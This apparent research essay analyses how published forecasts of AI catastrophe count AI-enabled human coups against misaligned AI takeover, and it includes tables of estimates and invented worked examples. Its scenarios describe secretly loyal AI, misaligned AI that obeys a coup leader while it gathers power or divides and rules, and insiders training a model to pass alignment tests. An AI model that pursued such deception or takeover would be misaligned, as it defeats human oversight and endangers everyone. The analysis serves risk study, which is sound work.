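"Failure-mode" is an engineering term for a way something can go wrong. It fits the runaway case well if the AI goes on to kill enough people, but it fits the mass-death case badly because the AI does exactly what the ruler wants. A forecaster could reply that any AI that helps murder a billion people has failed in the most important way, but that is a judgement about what AI *should* do, and it isn't obvious that a question about failure requires that judgement. If a company head committed the murders using secretly loyal AI that an army had deployed, the army would certainly say the AI had failed.

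How people classify the deaths could also depend on the weapon. Other questions in the series cover biological catastrophes and nanotechnology failures. If a ruler had an obedient AI design a virus, forecasters might reasonably count the result as a biological catastrophe and leave it out of the 35% for AI.

### How many people would a ruler have to kill?

The table below shows which cases count under each question. The ruler and developer cases appear together because few people die in either. Takeovers are assumed to be worldwide except where a question concerns individual countries.

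| Question | Ruler and developer | Runaway | Mass-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel and 2022 tournament: more than 10% dead in five years | No | Only if the AI kills that many | Probably, if the ruler kills that many in time |
| 2026 panel: authoritarian states | Adds one state, if the index reclassifies it | Unclear | Adds one state, if the index reclassifies it |
| 2022 tournament and *Conditional Trees*: fewer than 5,000 people left | No | Only if almost everyone dies | Only if almost everyone dies |
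| 2023 collaboration: extinction or a million-year collapse | No | Only if humanity dies out or collapses | Only if humanity dies out or collapses |
| 2023 outcome survey: low well-being from human misuse | Only if people are miserable | Unclear, and only if people are miserable | Only if survivors are miserable and at least half of humanity survives |
| *Conditional Trees*: administrative disempowerment | Yes, if AI imposes a listed restriction | Yes, if AI imposes a listed restriction | Yes, if AI imposes a listed restriction |
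| Metaculus: AI "failure-mode" | No | Only if the AI kills more than 10% | Doubtful, because the AI obeys |

A world ruler who killed people at the rate the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia, a quarter of the population in about four years, would pass the 10% threshold but fall far short of the thresholds for a million-year collapse or extinction. A ruler who killed 5% would not meet even the 10% threshold, despite having the same power and the same help from AI in seizing it.

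A death threshold therefore includes only the small part of power-grab risk in which the ruler commits mass murder. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that somebody will use AI to seize permanent control of the world, and a 5% chance that such a ruler would then kill more than a tenth of humanity. The forecaster's estimate of catastrophe would include only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% from this scenario and omit the other 9.5%. A reader might also mistake the 0.5% for misalignment risk.

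The outcome survey gives some idea of how much of the forecast extinction risk comes from deliberate human use of AI. The concerned group's medians were 0.5% for that cause and 15% for the two other causes combined, so the human share is about 3% of the total. For the sceptics, both figures were about 0.03%, so the human share is about half. These are rough calculations from small groups' medians, and extinction would be a strange goal for anyone who wants to rule. But the calculations suggest that reading an extinction forecast as misalignment risk is a much smaller mistake for the concerned group than for the sceptics.

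## What do individual researchers' published probabilities include?

Unlike participants in forecasting tournaments, who answer somebody else's question, researchers who publish their own estimates decide what to count and can explain their choices. This makes their figures easier to interpret, although each is only one person's opinion. Most of these researchers estimate misaligned takeover separately and either leave out power grabs by humans or combine them with other disasters. The clearest exception is Tom Davidson, who puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over 30 years at about 10%.

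### Christiano's 46%

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, whose essay supplied two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey of specialists, published an unusually detailed breakdown of his estimates. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and his answer depended on what they meant. His highest figure, which has four parts, was a 46% chance that humanity would have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

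| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| The AI that humans build doesn't take over, but it builds smarter AI and a takeover follows later | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity fails in some other way during rapid technological change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia, driving itself crazy or making unwise commitments | 15% |
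| Total | 46% |

The first two parts add up to a 22% chance of what Christiano calls "AI takeover". He defines this as an outcome in which "the world is governed by AI systems" and we failed to build AI that shares our values or cares a lot about helping us. In the ruler and developer cases, a human makes the decisions and AI enforces them, so AI systems aren't really governing. Both cases belong in the fourth part, as permanent dystopias.

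The mass-death case belongs in the third part if the ruler kills more than half of humanity, which is what Christiano meant by "most", and in the fourth part if the ruler kills, for example, a quarter. The runaway case is a takeover because the AI turns against even the person giving it orders and ends up in charge.

An AI that keeps enforcing a dead ruler's orders is harder to classify. AI systems would then govern the world, perhaps by values that hardly anyone alive shares, so a coup that began as a human-made dystopia could come to fit the definition of AI takeover. The four parts add up to the total, so Christiano must have meant to count each future only once, but his definitions don't determine which part includes this one.

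This breakdown therefore gives no separate number for power grabs, which make up an unknown share of the last two parts (24% in total). Quoting the 46% as Christiano's estimate of misaligned takeover more than doubles his actual figure. One reader asked him what to call the 46%, since "AI risk" seemed wrong when most of it wasn't risk "from AI" in his view.

Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within the same ten years. The 20% consists of the 9% in the third part and 11% from AI takeovers, so it overlaps with the 46% and can't be added to it.

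He trusted the fourth part less than the first. He wrote that only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend relying even on that. He said readers should treat all the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", because he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything new.

In the comments, one reader said that the risk of humanity "going crazy" after getting powerful AI seemed about as large as the risk of takeover, yet received far less attention. Another replied that this risk would probably be harder to influence because it would come later, after people had received a huge amount of help from superhuman AI. That may be true of a society that goes crazy slowly, but a coup could come early, since a plotter would want to act while few others had powerful AI.

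A third commenter gave similar estimates but worried less about disasters other than takeover, arguing that the world is robust and that derailing it would take active effort. This is a good reason to discount accidents but a weaker reason to discount coups, because coup plotters would be making that effort.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He was working at Open Philanthropy, but the views were his own. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

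| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes feasible to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
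| 4. Some deployed AI seeks power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises hold at about 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for misaligned power-seeking that doesn't fit all of them. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave only the new total, so we can't tell which premises he had come to find more likely.

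Premises 3 and 4 exclude most power grabs, because they cover only unintended behaviour by the AI. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that results from problems with an AI's objectives. An AI that loses money on the stock market by picking the wrong shares has done something unintended, but it isn't misaligned, because it was trying to do what it was meant to do.

Whether an AI is aligned depends on its designers' intentions, however bad those are. In one of his examples, Bob cares only about making as many paperclips as possible, and he builds Fred, an AI with the same goal. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to make paperclips, even if the results are terrible for everyone else. Likewise, an AI built to keep a dictator in power is fully aligned if it tries to do that.

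Carlsmith confirms in a footnote to the extra percentage point or two that he excludes scenarios in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways". His definition is mostly simple to apply to the four cases.

- He excludes the ruler and mass-death cases, because the AI does what it was built to do. A literal reader might object if a company had trained its AI to refuse to help with coups and the ruler talked it into helping anyway. The AI would then be seeking power in a way its designers didn't intend. But it would still be empowering a human, so the footnote suggests leaving this out too.
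- The developer case is less clear under the definition alone, because the company head intended the secret loyalty but most of the engineers didn't. Carlsmith assumes that behaviour such as lying and harming people is generally unintended, and a secretly loyal AI does both. Again, the footnote points towards excluding it.
- He includes the runaway case if it happens by 2070 and disempowers nearly everyone. It counts even if the plotter knew that the AI might keep the power. When designers expect unwanted power-seeking and deploy the AI anyway, he treats the behaviour as unintended, though he admits that this choice "isn't particularly principled".

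The outcome in the fifth premise could include rule by a dictator, because it requires the disempowerment of only *nearly* all of humanity, but the requirement for AI's causal role excludes it. In the 2023 collaboration between concerned experts and sceptics, by contrast, the test for AI's causal role could include a tyrant, but the definition of catastrophe excluded most tyrannies.

It is fairly clear what Carlsmith's estimate covers, but its size is much less certain. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had recently been thinking about.

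Some critics thought Carlsmith's method made his estimate too low. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Rob Bensinger said that about 95% confidence in avoiding such a disaster seemed far too high. He suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many steps, hesitates to call any step nearly certain, and so gets too low a probability when multiplying them together. For example, six steps at 80% each give 26%.

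Carlsmith replied that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also asked which scenarios his premises had missed, but excluded any that didn't involve misaligned, power-seeking AI. Even if a critic in this exchange had persuaded him to raise his estimate, it still wouldn't have included human-led coups.

Bensinger also complained that organisations habitually understated AI risk in public. He cited, among other examples, a 2017 80,000 Hours summary that put the risk of a severe catastrophe "caused by machine intelligence" within 100 years at 1% to 10%. He thought more than 80% of specialists would put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. After another participant challenged him to bet on this, he ran the 2021 survey whose two questions separated technical research from what deployers intended. The dispute was about the size of the estimate, but the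 80,000 Hours phrase was also vague about scope, since it could include catastrophes caused by AI obeying a human.

### One row in Ord's table

Carlsmith took his definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). A permanent dictatorship could meet this definition even if nobody died, and Ord discusses lasting dystopias in the book. But his well-known table of risks over the next hundred years has no row for them. The largest entries are:

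| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| All risks, including natural ones | 1 in 6 |

The runaway case fits the first row, but the ruler case doesn't, at least if "unaligned" means that the AI isn't doing what the person in charge wants. A human-made dystopia fits most naturally under "other risks from human activity", a residual category totaling 2%. That row also covers other dangers, so AI-enabled dictatorships account for less than 2%. A takeover by a method that nobody had imagined might belong under "unforeseen risks" instead. If a tyrant's engineered virus wiped out humanity, that would fit the row for pandemics.

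Which cases belong in the first row also depends on whose goals the AI has to share. If an AI counts as unaligned whenever it acts against humanity's interests, the ruler and developer cases could both belong there. But then the row would include AI that obeys its principal perfectly, which isn't what most researchers mean by misalignment.

Ord's table covers power grabs better than Carlsmith's report does, because it has a category that can include a lasting dictatorship. That advantage is lost when people quote only the first row. Carlsmith did this when he listed public estimates for his critics, giving Ord's figure as 10% by 2100, and a blogger reviewing the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also gave it as about 10%. Both were discussing misaligned AI, so they chose the right row. But a reader who took the 10% as Ord's estimate of all danger from AI would miss any probability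 he gave to people misusing it.

### Newer estimates

The same reviewer divided the risk more clearly than most. They gave a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone, and perhaps an 8% chance that AI would be *used* to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment "in other ways" in the near future.

The 2.6% is the product of the probabilities of five things that would all have to happen (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). The reviewer gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that current training methods fail to prevent catastrophic misalignment, and a 30% chance that better methods then fail too. They also gave a 40% chance that humanity doesn't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI can kill or disempower everyone.

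Because the 8% covers "other ways", it doesn't overlap with the 2.6%, and the two can be added to give about 10.6%. The runaway case belongs in the 2.6%, while the ruler case probably belongs in the 8%, depending on whether one person's rule counts as disempowering humanity. The 8% would also include terrorists wiping out humanity with an AI-designed virus, so it isn't an estimate for power grabs alone. The reviewer didn't explain how they reached 8%, although it is about three times the 2.6% they derived in five steps.

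The reviewer uses "p(doom)", the informal name for someone's probability of disaster, only for the 2.6%, then compares it with several other people's p(doom), including 20% for the researcher Carl Shulman and about a third for Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. If any of those figures include disasters caused by obedient AI, the comparison exaggerates how much these people disagree about misalignment.

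In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, Alexander bases his estimate on a "point of no return" after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humans. He would say 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives pushed them.

If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that its potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. He includes three possibilities in this figure:

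- The AIs are partly misaligned.
- The AIs are aligned to "a regime with abhorrent values".
- Something else goes wrong on the way to superintelligence, such as a nuclear war or a bioweapon that kills everyone.

The 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of futures, so it adds 0.8 × 30% = 24 percentage points, for a total of 44%. His p(doom) could therefore be 20% if it covers only AI that wants to eliminate humanity, or 44% if it covers any permanent loss of potential.

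The 24 points include a power grab only if the resulting regime's values are abhorrent. Alexander thinks things would probably go fine after most successful coups. He argues that a dictator with complete security and nearly unlimited wealth would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and that most people aren't that sadistic. He adds that many people would eventually live around other stars, too far away for the dictator to control. He could therefore believe coups are quite likely and still give this kind of catastrophe a low probability. For instance, if he expected a 20% chance of a coup and thought one coup in ten would produce an abhorrent regime, only 2 percentage points would count.

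He also doubts that a company head could pull off a coup. The plot would need help from people working on alignment and security. He compares it to a hospital chief executive persuading doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors, and such conspiracies are rare. He finds a government coup scarier, though he thinks Americans would have many chances to discover and prevent one.

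The hospital comparison is strong as long as the conspirators need many humans. It is weaker in Davidson's threat model, where obedient AI first replaces most of the staff. Even before that, a fairly small group might be enough. Davidson told Filan that the employees who shape a model's final behaviour could add an unreported stage of training. If they could also read the code for the company's alignment tests, they could train the model to pass without help from the people who run the tests. He therefore recommends keeping the two teams' work separate.

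Other recent figures are harder to interpret because they come with less explanation. In a 2026 comment, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of "AI takeover" in the next ten years at about 35% but didn't define the phrase. His organisation works on controlling AI that may be misaligned, so he probably meant misaligned takeover, but the phrase could also include a takeover in which AI obeys a human.

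Shlegeris was replying to a question about human extinction, but his 35% figure is for an AI takeover in the next decade. He said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and has about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction following a takeover in the next decade, though the extinction could come much later. Comparing the 35% with another person's estimate of extinction risk would overstate Shlegeris's own estimate of that risk about fourfold.

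In one summary, the philosopher William MacAskill, who works at Forethought, described the existential risk from AI takeover as high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example. He listed "human coups / concentration of power" separately, among other existential challenges, so his range clearly isn't meant to include power grabs. He didn't give a range for those in the summary.

### Davidson's estimate for coups

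Few researchers have published an explicit probability for AI-enabled power grabs. Tom Davidson's is the most useful because he specifies a country and, in one interview, a period. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (July 2025), the host asked about the risk over the next 30 years. Davidson guessed about 10% for the United States, according to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*. He said his guess would be around 2% if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends.

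The 2% and 10% figures may not measure the same thing, so the difference of 8 percentage points may not be the risk that AI adds. The 2% is the risk in an imagined future without the effects of AI. The 10% is an estimate for coups that use AI, some of which might have happened anyway by other means.

He gave Filan the same 10% for the United States, without specifying a time period, and called it "very made up". He considered it fairly likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI, that little will constrain their chief executives, and that those executives will want to use AI to increase their influence at least slightly. He was less sure that anyone would build a secret loyalty into the AI, or that the plan would work if they did. He suggested 40% for each of two such uncertain steps, which multiply to 16%, and treated that as roughly 10%.

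As he talked, Davidson began to think the answer should be higher, because either a company or the government could stage the coup and he might need to add the two risks. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. He didn't settle on a new figure, so the 10% is best treated as a rough guess that could easily have been 5% or 20%.

The table below shows how the main estimates treat the four cases. In every row except the last, the cases are takeovers of the whole world.

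| Estimate | Ruler and developer | Runaway | Mass-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 22% for AI takeover | No | Yes | No |
| Christiano: 46% in total | Yes, as a permanent dystopia | Yes | Yes |
| Carlsmith: 5%, later over 10% | No | Yes, if by 2070 | No |
| Ord: 1 in 10 for unaligned AI | No, on the usual meaning of "unaligned" | Yes | No, on the usual meaning of "unaligned" |
| Reviewer: 2.6% for misaligned AI | No | Yes | No |
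| Reviewer: 8% for other uses of AI | Yes, if one person's rule disempowers humanity | No | Probably |
| Alexander: 20% | No | Only if the AI wants to eliminate humanity | No |
| Alexander: further 30% | Only if the regime's values are abhorrent | Yes, if the AI curtails humanity's potential without eliminating it | Yes, if the harm is permanent |
| Shlegeris: 35% for AI takeover | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
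| Davidson: 10% for a coup in the US | Yes | Yes, if the coup succeeds before the AI takes over | Yes |

Davidson told Filan that his probability of AI takeover was also roughly 10%. The coup and takeover figures overlap when a coup relies on secretly misaligned AI, because the coup can succeed before the AI takes power for itself.

The 30-year figure also can't simply be scaled to other periods, because Davidson expects the dangerous period to end. Once AI runs the economy, government and army, people could program it so reliably against coups that one could happen only if most people wanted it. Most of the 10% may therefore fall within a few years, at a time that depends on how fast AI improves. The risk over the next five years may then differ from the roughly 1.7% it would be if the risk were the same every year.

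When the podcast's host asked about the next five years, Davidson didn't give a probability. He said he wouldn't see a risk over such a short period if AI couldn't speed up AI research. But he said he couldn't rule out that AI would automate this research within three years, that a few people would control superintelligent AI a year later, and that a coup would follow a year after that.

Davidson's 10% covers only the United States. He thinks coups are more likely in China and Russia, where leaders have already removed many of the checks on their power, but he gave Filan no figures for them. The chance of an AI-enabled coup in at least one country must be at least as high as the chance of one in the United States. The chance that somebody gains permanent control of the world could be much lower, since a US dictator might rule only the United States. However, Davidson thinks such a dictator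 would be more likely than a democratic government to try to dominate other countries. In a democracy, some powerful groups would object on principle, and competition between AI companies would keep prices low for foreign buyers. A dictator could override the objectors and force the companies to charge foreign buyers as much as they could pay.

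## When is a power grab counted twice, left out or read as misalignment?

Davidson's rough estimates of 10% for a coup in the United States and 10% for AI takeover overlap, so their combined probability would be below 20% even if they covered the same place and period. The correct total depends on the size of the overlap, and so does the error from adding or relabeling such figures.

### A thousand invented futures

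Let M stand for a misaligned takeover, and H for an attempted human power grab that brings about a takeover, whoever ends up in control. (A coup that fails and changes nothing isn't part of H.) The chance that at least one of them happens is

P(M or H) = P(M) + P(H) − P(M and H).

The last term removes the futures that would otherwise be counted twice.

The following numbers are invented and describe 1,000 equally likely futures.

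| What happens | Futures |
|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover that no human power grab set in motion (M alone) | 100 |
| Human power grab in which the AI obeys (H alone) | 60 |
| Human power grab in which the AI ends up with the power (both, as in the runaway case) | 20 |
| Neither | 820 |

P(M) is 12%, P(H) is 8% and the overlap is 2%, so the chance of a takeover of either kind is 12 + 8 − 2 = 18%, or 180 of the 1,000 futures. This calculation can easily go wrong in three ways.

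- Double counting: someone adds the two headings and gets 200 futures, which is 20 too many.
- Omission: someone reports only M as the risk of takeover and gets 120 futures. This leaves out 60, a third of all the takeovers.
- Absorption: someone reports the correct total of 180 but calls it the risk of misalignment. Only 120 of those futures involve a misaligned takeover, so this overstates the risk by half.

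People can also combine these errors. Anyone who adds the headings and calls the total misalignment risk reports 200 futures instead of 120, two-thirds too many. Subtraction can also undercount power grabs, even when all the answers are consistent. Subtracting the 120 misaligned takeovers from the total of 180 leaves only 60 of the 80 power grabs, because the other 20 were also misaligned takeovers.

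If a source publishes only the 12% and the 8%, readers can't work out the total. It would be 20% if AI never kept the power after a human power grab, and 12% if it always did.

### How to recognise each error

Double counting is likely when one heading depends on what a human did and the other on what the AI did. For example, the runaway case fits both "catastrophe from deliberate misuse" and "catastrophe from AI with goals nobody intended".

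A respondent has probably counted some takeovers twice if their answers for the separate headings add up to more than their answer for a takeover of any kind. Analysts have to check this person by person, because the medians needn't add up anyway. For example, a respondent can consistently answer 12% and 8% for two headings and 18% for any takeover, because some takeovers fit both headings. An analyst who adds the first two answers and publishes the total as 20% has made a mistake.

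The excess can also have a psychological cause. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) found that people judge an event more likely when its description splits it into parts. In one such experiment, participants put the chance that someone in the United States dies of natural causes at 58%. Others gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. The three causes don't overlap, so double counting can't explain the extra 15 points.

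A respondent's written reasons would be better evidence of double counting if they describe the same scenario under both headings. A separate estimate of the overlap would also help. If the probabilities a respondent gives under the two headings add up to 2 percentage points more than their total, and they also give a 2% chance to a takeover that fits both headings, double counting is a good explanation.

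A question can leave out a power grab if it counts only outcomes in which many people die or all humans lose control, or if it covers only AI acting "without human direction". Two narrow headings can also both miss the runaway case, in which a human starts the takeover and an AI finishes it. If one heading covers AI that acts without human direction and the other covers humans who rule through obedient AI, they include 100 + 60 = 160 futures and miss the 20 runaway ones.

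Omission is harder to find in the data. Sometimes respondents describe coups in the comments under "other", or their figures for the listed causes add up to less than their total. Somebody who gives 18% to any takeover but 12% to the only cause on the list leaves 6 points unexplained. But if the general question has the same restriction as the list, the answers will agree and the omission won't show in the data. The only way to notice it then is to check whether the question covers a specific case, such as a bloodless coup by a head of government.

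Researchers could also mention human power grabs to half of the respondents and see whether that half gives higher estimates. Even a clear difference would be ambiguous. The other half may have left power grabs out, or they may have included them but given a lower figure because the question didn't mention them.

Power grabs usually get read as misalignment after the respondents have finished. They estimate the chance of any catastrophe involving AI, and somebody later presents the result as the chance of losing control of AI. The phrase "AI takeover" makes this easy because it fits both the broad question and the narrow label. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error because the number itself is correct.

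The simplest way to check an estimate's label is to compare it with the original question. If respondents also answered a question about misalignment alone, their individual answers can show whether the label is right. For example, someone who gives 6% to any takeover and 0% to misaligned takeover must have had another kind of takeover in mind, so it would be wrong to call their 6% misalignment risk.

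### Why the two risks aren't independent

Two events are independent if one happening doesn't change the chance of the other. The chance of both is then P(M) × P(H). With the invented figures, this would be 0.12 × 0.08 = 0.96%, or about 10 futures out of 1,000. The example has 20, so it assumes that the two risks tend to occur together.

One reason to expect this is that both kinds of takeover need very capable AI. If such AI arrives in 500 of the 1,000 futures, and all the takeovers happen in those, the chance within them is 24% for M and 16% for H. Even if the two are independent there, both happen in 0.24 × 0.16 × 500 ≈ 19 futures. In this example, the shared requirement doubles the overlap, even though neither kind of takeover makes the other more likely.

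Shared safeguards have a similar effect. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that alignment audits, protection against tampering with a model's weights, and clear rules for military AI would reduce the risks of both human takeover and misaligned AI takeover. Neglecting these safeguards would leave a world exposed to both. The same participant guessed that putting all AI development into a single project would make a human takeover more likely but a misaligned AI takeover less likely.

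A human power grab might also directly raise or lower the chance of a misaligned takeover, and people in the discussion disagreed about which. A critic argued that much of the danger from misaligned AI comes from developers racing each other, and that a human takeover would end the race. By this argument, if a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and a misaligned takeover nearly all of it, a successful coup would be an improvement whenever the chance of misaligned takeover would otherwise be above 10%. The critic acknowledged that this assumes the risks are uncorrelated.

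Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, agreed that a successful coup would probably mean less remaining risk from misaligned AI. As one reason, Finnveden wrote that it "seems like alignment is working" if AI systems able to take over a country did so on someone's orders and then handed that person the power.

But this also weakens the critic's argument. Coup plotters have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they can't easily get other people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the plot. Finnveden therefore thought an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. If the AI passes up that chance, it was probably well aligned, and a misaligned takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup. On this view, successful human takeovers mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over.

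In the invented figures, a coup causes a loss of 10%. If the chance of a misaligned takeover is only 3% in futures where the AI would obey a coup leader, the coup prevents a loss of only 3%. The critic's rule instead uses the 12% chance of a misaligned takeover across all futures, so the coup looks slightly better than no coup, with a loss of 10% compared with about 12%.

Another participant doubted that the AI's obedience would be strong evidence that it was aligned. A misaligned AI that found it convenient to take over the United States through humans might keep using them while it gathered more power. The more often a misaligned AI would do this, the weaker the evidence from its obedience. Suppose there is a 50% chance before the coup that the AI is misaligned, and an aligned AI always hands over the power. If a misaligned AI would hand it over 20% of the time, seeing the AI obey lowers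 the chance of misalignment to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) ≈ 17%. If it would do so 90% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50) ≈ 47%.

The same participant thought a successful coup would also be a bad sign for alignment, because a society that had failed to take available precautions against something almost nobody wants would probably have neglected basic alignment work as well. Countries might also keep competing recklessly. Finnveden replied that a country with a large lead in AI could probably end the international race soon, but conceded that this wouldn't work if the race was close.

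These positions are easier to reconcile if we separate attempted coups from coups that leave a human in power. An attempt can make a misaligned takeover more likely, but if a human is still in charge afterwards, that is at least some evidence that the AI is aligned. H includes power grabs in which the AI keeps the power, so the overlap depends on how attempts affect the chance of a misaligned takeover. In the example, that chance is 20 / 80 = 25% when H happens and 100 / 920 ≈ 11% when it doesn't.

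An attempted power grab could help misaligned AI in several ways. Plotters might train AI to hide its loyalties and pass audits, put one company's systems throughout the army, or follow an AI adviser's plan that they don't fully understand. The AI might also start the process itself by offering ambitious people more power and gaining influence through them. One participant called this "divide and rule" and compared it to the conquistadors' methods.

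Fear of misalignment, by contrast, could stop people from attempting a coup. On the podcast AXRP, Davidson told Filan that a president who knew the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army. Filan thought that even a small doubt might deter a company head. A 1-in-20 chance of causing an AI takeover is a big gamble for somebody who already has a comfortable life, and a coup would probably require spreading the company's AI more widely than planned.

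Davidson agrees that companies worried about misalignment would hesitate. But he expects many of them not to be very worried and to deploy their AI widely anyway. A coup plot might then add little to the danger they had already accepted. So misalignment should reduce the overlap if everyone can see it, but not if it is hidden, because then it wouldn't deter anyone.

### What happens if the overlap is larger?

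If coup attempts make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, 20 runaway cases out of 80 power grabs may be too few. The table compares the original example with one that has the same number of takeovers, but in which the AI keeps the power in 60 of the 80 power grabs.

| | Original example | Larger overlap |
|---|---|---|
| M alone | 100 | 100 |
| H alone | 60 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 60 |
| Correct total | 180 | 180 |
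| Double counting: M and H added together | 200 (11% too high) | 240 (33% too high) |
| Omission: only M reported | 120 (33% too low) | 160 (11% too low) |
| Absorption: all 180 called misalignment | 50% too high | 12.5% too high |

Double counting triples, while omission and absorption shrink, because each power grab in H can cause only one of these problems. If the AI keeps the power, adding H and M counts the event twice. If the AI obeys, the event is missing from M, and someone can either leave it out or mislabel it as misalignment.

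The most likely counting error therefore depends on how well one expects alignment to go. If most coup leaders would lose control of their AI, a figure for misaligned takeover is a fairly good estimate of the total, and adding a separate figure for coups could count many takeovers twice. If the AI would usually obey, adding the figures causes little double counting, and the more serious error is to leave the coups out or call them misalignment.

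### Who takes over first, and who is in control at the end?

In the runaway case, the coup leader may govern for a while before the AI takes over. Finnveden described a version in which the AI systems are almost certain to end up in control, but keep the human leader for now because this is convenient for international politics. The leader believes he or she is in charge. Finnveden left open whether this is a human or an AI takeover, and pointed out that the practical consequences are the same either way. A survey's results would still depend on which label is used.

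The original example shows how much if the human rules for a while in 15 of the 20 runaway futures and the AI keeps the power from the start in the other five.

| Question | Human | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes over first? | 75 | 105 | 180 |
| Who is in control at the end? | 60 | 120 | 180 |

Either question works by itself, because each takeover gets exactly one answer. Combining answers from different questions causes errors. Adding the 75 futures in which a human takes over first to the 120 in which AI is in control at the end gives 195, which counts 15 futures twice. Adding the 105 in which AI takes over first to the 60 in which a human is in control at the end gives 165, which leaves out the same 15.

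The difference grows with the overlap. If there are 60 runaway futures and the human again rules for a while in three-quarters of them, humans take over first in 65 of the 180 takeovers (36%) but are in control at the end in only 20 (11%). Two forecasters who agree about every one of these futures could still give very different answers about the danger from human power grabs.

Some forecasters avoid the overlap by estimating human takeover only for futures without an AI takeover. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios, gives the team's guesses of how likely a chief executive is to use AI to become dictator. The guesses range from 2% to 20%, "conditional on avoiding AI takeover", and would be higher if they included small groups seizing power together. If "avoiding" means avoiding it for good, the condition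 excludes cases where a chief executive takes power and later loses it to the AI.

However, adding a conditional figure like this directly to someone's probability of AI takeover slightly overstates the total. In the original example, 880 futures have no misaligned takeover, and a human seizes power in 60 of them, so the conditional chance is 60 / 880 ≈ 6.8%. Adding this to the 12% for misaligned takeover gives 18.8%. Multiplying the 6.8% by the 88% chance of no misaligned takeover gives 6%, and adding that to the 12% gives the correct total of 18%.

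The mistake is small here because misaligned takeover is unlikely. It would be larger for a forecaster who gives misaligned takeover a 50% chance, and human takeover a 20% chance if that doesn't happen. The total should be 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%, but simple addition would give 70%.

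## Which published figures can be compared with each other?

Readers can safely conclude that one group is more worried than another only if both groups' figures are about the same event over the same period. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone working with such probabilities has to distinguish between extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment.

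The table below compares the main estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the 25% from the 2026 summit of existential-risk specialists. Group figures are medians, except the 18%, which is a mean. "Yes" and "no" give the more natural reading of the wording. "Unclear" means the wording doesn't settle the case, or the answer depends on something the case leaves open, such as how many people die. Takeovers are worldwide except in the last row.

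| Source and figure | Population | Date | Period | Outcome | Cause required | Ruler | Developer | Runaway | Mass-death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, general question: 5% | AI researchers | 2023 | No deadline | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI advances | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Grace and colleagues, loss of control: 10% | AI researchers | 2023 | No deadline | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Humans unable to control AI | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
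| Bensinger: 30% | AI risk specialists | 2021 | No deadline | Future worth drastically less | AI not doing what its deployers wanted | No | Yes | Yes | No |
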